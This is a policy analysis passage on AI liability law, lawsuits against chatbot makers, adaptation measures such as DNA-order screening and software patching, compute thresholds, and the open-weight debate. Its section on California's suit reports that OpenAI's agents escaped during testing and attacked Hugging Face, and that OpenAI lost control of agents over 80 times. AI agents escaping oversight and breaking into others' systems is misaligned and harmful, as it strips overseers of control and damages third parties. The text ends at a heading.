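The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights. The bill has no compute threshold. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's SB 53 lost liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies.

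American judges are deciding when existing law makes AI companies liable for harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The ruling will encourage other claimants, but no appeal court reviewed it and no jury decided whether the app's design caused the death.

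OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached their son on suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT maker touts how AI benefits Californians amid safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI responded that he had misused the product and bypassed its safeguards. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Both cases were still pending at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles*.

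State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to make Altman pay personally. Personal claims could matter more against the founder of a small developer, who may still have money after the company has run out. By November at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

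The chatbot cases are among the easier ones to bring because the companies keep the conversations, one company usually made both the model and the app, and the family knows which product the victim used. A family would have far less evidence if the victim had talked to an open-weight model on his own laptop.

### California's suit over cyberattacks

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit specifically about such cyberattacks.

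The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. It also alleges that, weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

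California makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** State law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

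The nuisance claim avoids some of the problems the hospital's patient faces. The state doesn't have to find an injured person or add up her losses, and it can ask the court to stop a danger before a larger disaster. No criminal came between OpenAI and the attack either. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Other developers may conclude that producing such warnings and records is risky, as Ramakrishnan fears.

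International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations if it treated each misled customer as a separate one. Even so, a court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

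OpenAI told the Associated Press, in the report carried by Scripps News, that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

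If California wins, its theory could apply to an agent built on a model of any size. A private company seeking compensation for a similar attack would more likely sue for negligence, and might recover little for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to such losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers seems a clear example.

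### Whether following safety rules should protect a company

In American tort law, breaking a safety statute can help prove negligence, while obeying one usually helps a company's defence but does not decide the case. Similarly, under the EU's directive, a breach of safety rules can create a presumption that a product is defective, but compliance does not by itself prove that the product is safe.

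Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give compliance much more weight. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. This would give companies a clear standard to meet and a reason to accept oversight before an accident. But if the certifiers set the standard too low, victims would lose their claims and courts could not correct it. Ball now works at OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection.

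Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the proposals he published on 30 November 2026 call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models but would keep companies liable even when they comply. Weil would also keep full liability and use regulation to cover what lawsuits can't. His examples include open releases that help competitors catch up and so push the whole industry to take more risks, since no court would trace a later accident back to the release. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but considers liability alone inadequate. He calls for regulation before harm occurs, with experts who can check what developers investigate.

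Protection from lawsuits only attracts companies that are worried about being sued. In the worked example, the small developer's expected damages were $50,000, so complete immunity would be worth no more than that, and the developer would not spend $200,000 on a precaution to qualify for it.

Most developers of models below the American thresholds have no safety statute to comply with. If sued, one might argue that legislators deliberately left models like its own out of SB 53, so nobody could reasonably expect it to test for dangerous abilities. The claimant could respond by citing the statute's findings, in which the Legislature accepted that such models may come to pose catastrophic risks.

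## Protecting the places where harm would be done

The hospital in the liability example may never learn which model the criminals used, but it can install the software update that would have stopped their malware. Other policies work the same way, by protecting likely targets or controlling the materials an attack needs. They apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Their supporters expect dangerous capabilities to spread however models are regulated, and want governments to put these protections in place before that happens.

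### Adaptation and the adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Rules on training and release try to change those two things, and they become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A rule that restricted a fixed level of capability might one day have to cover individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

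Their framework divides adaptation by the stage of an attack it interrupts. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by denying the attacker something he needs. Defence lowers his chance of success if he tries anyway. Remedy limits the damage if he succeeds. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), require a second employee to approve access (defence), and keep false documents among the real ones so that buyers can't rely on what the criminal steals (remedy).

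The table sorts measures against three threats in the same way.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks | Treatments, vaccines, hospital capacity |
| Cyberattack | Detecting and prosecuting intruders | Repairing flaws before attackers use them | Backups, spare power, rehearsed repairs |
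| Fraud and impersonation | Blocking faked phone numbers and scam advertisements | Delaying and checking suspicious payments | Refunds |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside rules on models. One of them, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds. The group recommends testing models before deployment and releasing them in stages, partly because both give everyone else time to prepare.

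The time available to protect these places depends on the period between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer ends because matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper each year, and helping a terrorist, for example by guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid, takes a fixed level of ability.

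She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by using better forecasts and tests to start it earlier, and a limited delay before developers publish comparable open models to end it later. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in early 2025 that its models were close to doing this.

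### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A genetic sequence can't harm anyone until someone makes the molecule, so biology still has a physical bottleneck. Laboratories usually order custom DNA from specialised companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, many of these companies compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and look into the customer before filling, delaying or refusing the order.

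Leading suppliers agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009, and the American government issued voluntary guidance the next year. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

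Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the laboratory, must block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

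The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, has several gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes criticism from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warns that buyers could get around the minimum length by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter existing organisms without ordering a whole sequence.

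The European Commission proposed EU-wide screening rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". It would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It would also set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

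Tests have found weaknesses both in the screening software and in how suppliers use it. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that the software's makers sent out fixes before the paper appeared. In 2024, Esvelt's group at MIT reported that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tested had filled orders that proper screening should have stopped.

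Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who tried three at random, with no supplier warning the others, would have about a 63% chance of finding one that filled it:

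1 − 0.72^3 ≈ 0.63

A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would need only one attempt. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to keep that information hard to find.

DNA suppliers pay for screening and can pass the cost to their customers, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage against those that don't. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market for this reason. Bills are before both chambers of Congress. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Agreeing was fairly easy for them because the cost falls mostly on DNA suppliers.

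A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids. By ChinaTalk's count, about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules on who may sell in the United States could push foreign companies to screen as well. However, such rules would give suppliers without American customers no reason to screen.

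### Early access for defenders and the speed of repairs

An attacker who has found a software flaw needs no supplier, so the main defence against AI-assisted hacking is to find and repair flaws first. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026, giving selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model. The partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

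A head start of this kind protects people only after several steps. The model finds a possible flaw, a programmer confirms that it is real, someone writes and tests a repair (a patch), the maker distributes it, and each user installs it. AI can greatly speed up the first steps. Bernardi and colleagues cite a competition for systems that repair software automatically, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

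The later steps are slower. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts 59 days later. Some machines were still unpatched the following month, when another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, over the year, organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws that attackers were exploiting in equipment such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

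Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, with filters, about two months after it announced Glasswing. If the filters had failed, a two-month head start would have done little for users who patched as slowly as the hospitals did in 2017. If the filters hold, the head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without them, which may take much longer.

With early access, defenders can also find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. If a model finds 5,000 serious flaws and maintainers can repair 300 a month, 1,400 will remain after a year. Each patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. AI makes that comparison quicker, so a user who waits a month to install an update may be in more danger than before the maker published it.

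Anthropic pays for the use of its model, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software also need money to check reports and write patches. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will put part of the cost on manufacturers by requiring them to provide security updates for as long as they expect customers to use a product, normally at least five years. Hospitals and factories must still pay to test and install the updates, and some of their equipment is too old to get any. Patching also doesn't stop an attacker from using a password that an employee has given away.

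### Duties to stop fraud and impersonation

Small models can already write convincing messages and copy a person's voice, and a criminal can run them at home. But he still needs a telephone network or website to reach the victim, and usually a bank account to receive the money. Legislators can put duties on the companies that run these services. Unlike the small developers discussed under liability, banks and telephone companies are easy to find and can usually afford to pay.

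Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the receiving bank has a reason to look for criminals among its own account holders. The duty started about 15 months after Parliament passed the law behind it.

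In December 2024, Singapore also made telephone companies liable for some scam losses. If someone loses money through a phishing message, the bank pays if it failed in a listed duty, such as alerting customers to outgoing payments in real time. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block or filter scam texts as the rules require, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. In the United States, telephone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks since 2021. The signature shows whether a caller is entitled to use the number on the screen, but not whether the caller is honest, and older equipment often drops it.

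EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a similar approach to online platforms. A platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would have to compensate the bank that refunded the victim. This would give platforms some reason to turn away advertisers whose scams now earn them money.

Banks also use AI to spot unusual payments. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends this among several defensive uses. Because fraud is rare, most of the payments that even an accurate detector stops are legitimate. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of legitimate payments. It stops 95 frauds and 9,999 legitimate payments. The bank has to pay people to check those alerts while customers wait.

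The British refunds don't cover payments abroad, cryptocurrency transfers or larger companies. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. Calling back on a known number would have been a simple defence. Refunds also do little for people who are humiliated or frightened by a cloned voice but lose no money.

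### Cheap attacks and late defences

A government should compare the cost of protecting hospitals with the damage the protection would prevent, even if an attack costs far less than the defence. An attacker needs only one weak hospital, whereas the government has to protect all of them, so an attack might cost $50,000 and the protection $20 million. If there is a 5% chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $50 million. A defence that halves the chance saves $25 million, which is more than it costs. A single hospital would bear only a small part of the loss and may decide not to pay for its share of the protection, so the defence may need public money or a legal duty.

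Delays in putting protections in place are harder to fix. The American policy on DNA screening will have taken 29 months to go from Trump's order in May 2025 to full effect in October 2027. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 14-fold in that time. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 7 × 10^24 at the end, below both the EU and American thresholds. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

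Defenders may not get a warning either if a dangerous ability first appears in a model below the American thresholds. A new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner accepts that buffers may prove too short and that attacks could then do enormous damage. She is especially pessimistic about the case where several new threats arrive within a few years. Her argument is about people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against highly capable systems that escape human control.

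She replies that restricting access indefinitely would be worse, because a government would have to watch more and more people and computers as the necessary training got cheaper, and would still fail to stop the spread. Many defences are also useful if forecasts about AI are wrong. Patches stop ordinary criminals, and according to 王, the vaccine research and hospital preparation that Gronvall wants would help in a natural pandemic.

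Toner supports short delays that give a particular defence time to take effect. Suppose a developer planned an April 2027 release of the weights of a model with strong biological abilities. Waiting six months would let the new screening rules for federally funded laboratories come fully into force first. Private buyers could still order from suppliers that don't screen, unless Congress had acted by then.

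## The case against new rules for smaller models

Screening DNA orders and patching hospital computers put no duties on model developers. Opponents of new rules for smaller models would keep developers free of such duties and rely on existing criminal law and lawsuits. They argue that new duties would add little deterrence and would cost small companies far more, relative to their size, than the laboratories they compete with. The duties might also discourage developers from publishing the open-weight models that many businesses and researchers rely on.

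### Relying on existing law

The best-known defender of this position is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post of 13 September 2026, which responded to calls from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow the development of the most advanced models. Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but not to demand an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He wrote that a damaging cyberattack would expose their companies to enormous claims and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. He also saw no need for evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

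The usual objection to relying on existing law is that it acts only after harm. Sacks can answer that the prospect of a lawsuit changes behaviour beforehand. That is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have so much to lose, but less plausible for a small developer, which can't lose more than it owns. Customers also exert little pressure when the model is free to download and the victims are strangers to them. So liability and the market do least to restrain small developers, the ones Sacks most wants to leave alone.

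Amodei rejects the claim that liability alone is enough, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He favours combining liability with rules. A small developer covered by those rules would pay for compliance and could still be sued.

Sacks also worries about delay. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A start-up that spends $1 million a month would spend $3 million during a three-month queue before its model earned anything. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear. A better answer is that a duty to run a short test or report an accident creates no queue,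 because neither requires official approval.

### Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Sacks disputed this the same day in a post on X, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes. He pointed to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and that even California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. He called 10^25 a "stale definition" that the EU had invented three years earlier.

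OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean opinion piece, quotes the conclusion that the practical effect would be "sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible". A start-up that fine-tuned a smaller open-weight model would presumably take on all the duties.

That conclusion does not account for the size test in the framework behind the bill. If the final bill keeps the test, the start-up has no duties, whichever model it fine-tunes. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point in October 2025, when Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back its rivals. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

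Sacks's figure of 10^27 may also be wrong for Anthropic. If McCandlish's unverified claim about the 2026 Claude models is true, a threshold based on that figure would miss most of the recent models from Anthropic, one of the two companies Sacks calls the frontier.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is outdated as a way to single out the leading developers. But if training has become three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP can now train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP three years ago, so a model at the threshold is much more capable than one was when the EU chose the number.

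The objection still holds in part, because Congress could later weaken or remove the size test but keep the low compute threshold, and smaller companies would then face the duties Sacks describes. The draft bill is also still changing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that parts of it could be improved.

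### What compliance costs

David Sacks's economic argument is that richer companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Even people who start from the same data disagree about the size of that cost.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meet the requirements. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission relied on a study it had ordered, in which researchers estimated the working time for each task and multiplied it by a wage.

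The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to reach a much higher figure. It warned in 2021 that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Most of that was the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch, which the study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. Researchers from the study team replied that a company which already had such a system would pay far less.

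Both estimates concern high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and were made before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities. For the American state laws, analysts would need to estimate costs separately for each kind of developer, because the duties range from a short transparency report to a yearly independent audit.

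A hypothetical example shows how a fixed cost affects companies of different sizes. Suppose meeting all of a law's requirements costs $500,000 a year, for two safety specialists and an outside evaluation, while a short automated test costs $20,000.

| Rule | Firm with $5 million in revenue | Firm with $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties for everyone | 10% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |
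| Full duties, but the large firm's cost 20 times as much | 10% | 0.2% |
| Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | 0.01% |
| Short test for everyone, full duties only after a worrying result | 0.4% if the model passes | 0.0004% if the model passes |

If the small firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the cost of the full duties would wipe out that profit. The large firm would hardly notice the cost, even if having many models made it 20 times as high.

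A revenue test removes this burden from the small firm. It also seems unlikely to discourage a company from growing, since $500,000 is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that has just reached $500 million. But nobody has to test the small firm's model, so any remaining risk falls on the people the model could harm. The small firm may also lose a supplier if a large developer decides an open-weight release isn't worth the work of complying with the rules.

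Making duties rise with measured capability would bring dangerous small models back under the rules, but would reintroduce some of the cost. Suppose the short test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, as in the earlier screening example. The average cost for a harmless model is then:

$20,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $45,000

That is 0.9% of the small firm's revenue, which most companies could afford. However, one harmless developer in 20 would have to pay $520,000, more than a year's profit. A government could pay for the expert examination instead, but taxpayers would then bear the cost of false alarms.

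### Open models and competition

Small companies often build on models that others have published, as Cursor did with a Chinese one. In July 2026, Sacks named Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines as another example, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). US policymakers were then discussing restrictions on Chinese models, and Sacks argued that treating those models as tainted by stolen intellectual property would badly damage American open-source development.

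Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Big tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) named Anthropic as a notable absentee. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

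The signatories argue that open weights let a business or university use an advanced model without training one or paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and change suppliers. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers then lowers prices. On security, they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. If everyone depended on a few closed models, a failure in one would affect many people.

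The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but cites no studies or figures to show that the security benefits outweigh them. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the companies that train and run them.

The letter's signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms. They don't discuss compute thresholds or a short test before publication. Someone could accept nearly everything in the letter and still support such a test if it were cheap and most models passed.

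Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues give a more careful account of the benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open weights allow some research that closed services prevent. A scientist who simulates how people behave online may need a model that produces toxic speech, which most commercial filters block. Companies also regularly retire closed models, so other researchers can't repeat experiments that used them. But researchers studying how a model acquired its biases usually need the training data too, which open weights don't include.

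Kapoor and colleagues are similarly cautious about competition. Open models help companies that build applications, but do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Exempting small developers from safety rules would not close a gap of that size, although an expensive rule could widen it.

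American rules could also favour foreign developers. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Sacks argued that American approval requirements would help Chinese companies compete. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) adds that American regulators can't directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of weights. Regulators could reduce American developers' disadvantage by requiring American hosting sites and cloud companies to test both foreign and domestic models. American customers would then pay for some of those tests through higher prices, and users elsewhere could still download the Chinese model untested.

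### The marginal-risk test

Opponents of restrictions often ask what a model adds to dangers that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues call this its marginal risk. An open model that explains a pathogen adds little if a web search gives the same explanation, whereas one that helps a novice past a difficult laboratory step may add a lot. They set out six things that an analysis of misuse should do:

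1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence for the fourth step. The study of biological weapons also left out the existing risk, the ease of defence and the uncertainties. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

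Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from software that searches for security flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and no criminal was known to have used an open model successfully for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image editing software had existed for decades, but open models let unskilled people produce such images of a particular person, and anyone could remove the safeguards. Because the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, they thought it more practical to act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

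The conclusion about security flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly favour attackers. It concerned models from early 2024, long before Mythos Preview, so it can't establish how dangerous a small model is now.

The test also doesn't establish when a restriction is justified. Kapoor and colleagues say that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of. If legislators refuse to act without evidence for the fourth step, someone has to collect it, and a small developer has little reason to pay for a study that might count against its product. Requiring a short test would supply some of that evidence without stopping publication.

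The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose ten open models appear one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack by one percentage point. Each adds little compared with the model before it, but together they raise the chance from 5% to 15%. A regulator who used the test would need to compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival model.

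## How much danger lies below the thresholds

An evaluator judging whether a small model adds danger needs to know how it compares with the strongest models and whether anyone has done harm with a similar model. Most comparisons cover open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. But models on either side of a compute threshold can be open-weight or closed.

### Where current models stand

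DeepSeek says that it pretrained its V4 Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens and that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. The rule of thumb gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, just short of the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained several specialist versions with reinforcement learning and distilled them into one model. If those later stages took more than about 6% as much compute as pretraining, V4 Pro is above the threshold.

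*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a model with 40 billion active parameters. Z.ai says it trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP before later training. Reaching the American threshold would have taken about 15 times as much pretraining compute. No compute total is public for the model's successors, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that they share a base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later training.

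It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, falls below the thresholds. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but that figure alone isn't enough to estimate its training compute.

Most of the other figures below come from Epoch AI, which marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The figure for Nemotron-4, Nvidia's open-weight model, comes from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

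| Model | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | American state thresholds (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 | Open | 6.8 × 10^24 plus later training | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 9.4 × 10^24 plus later training | Uncertain | Below |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Open | Unknown | Unknown | Probably below |
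| Kimi K3 | Open | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Open | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Probably above |

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published training compute totals for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any Claude Opus model from 4.5 to 4.8, so it is unknown whether these models exceed either threshold.

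Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in January 2026. Grok 4 had scored 147 six months earlier with about 86 times as much compute. GPT-5 had scored 150. The uncertainty ranges are about ten points wide, so the three models are practically tied. GPT-4, which was already above 10^25 FLOP when the EU chose that threshold, scored 126. A model well below that threshold can therefore be far more capable than one that was above it in 2023.

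### How far open models trail the best

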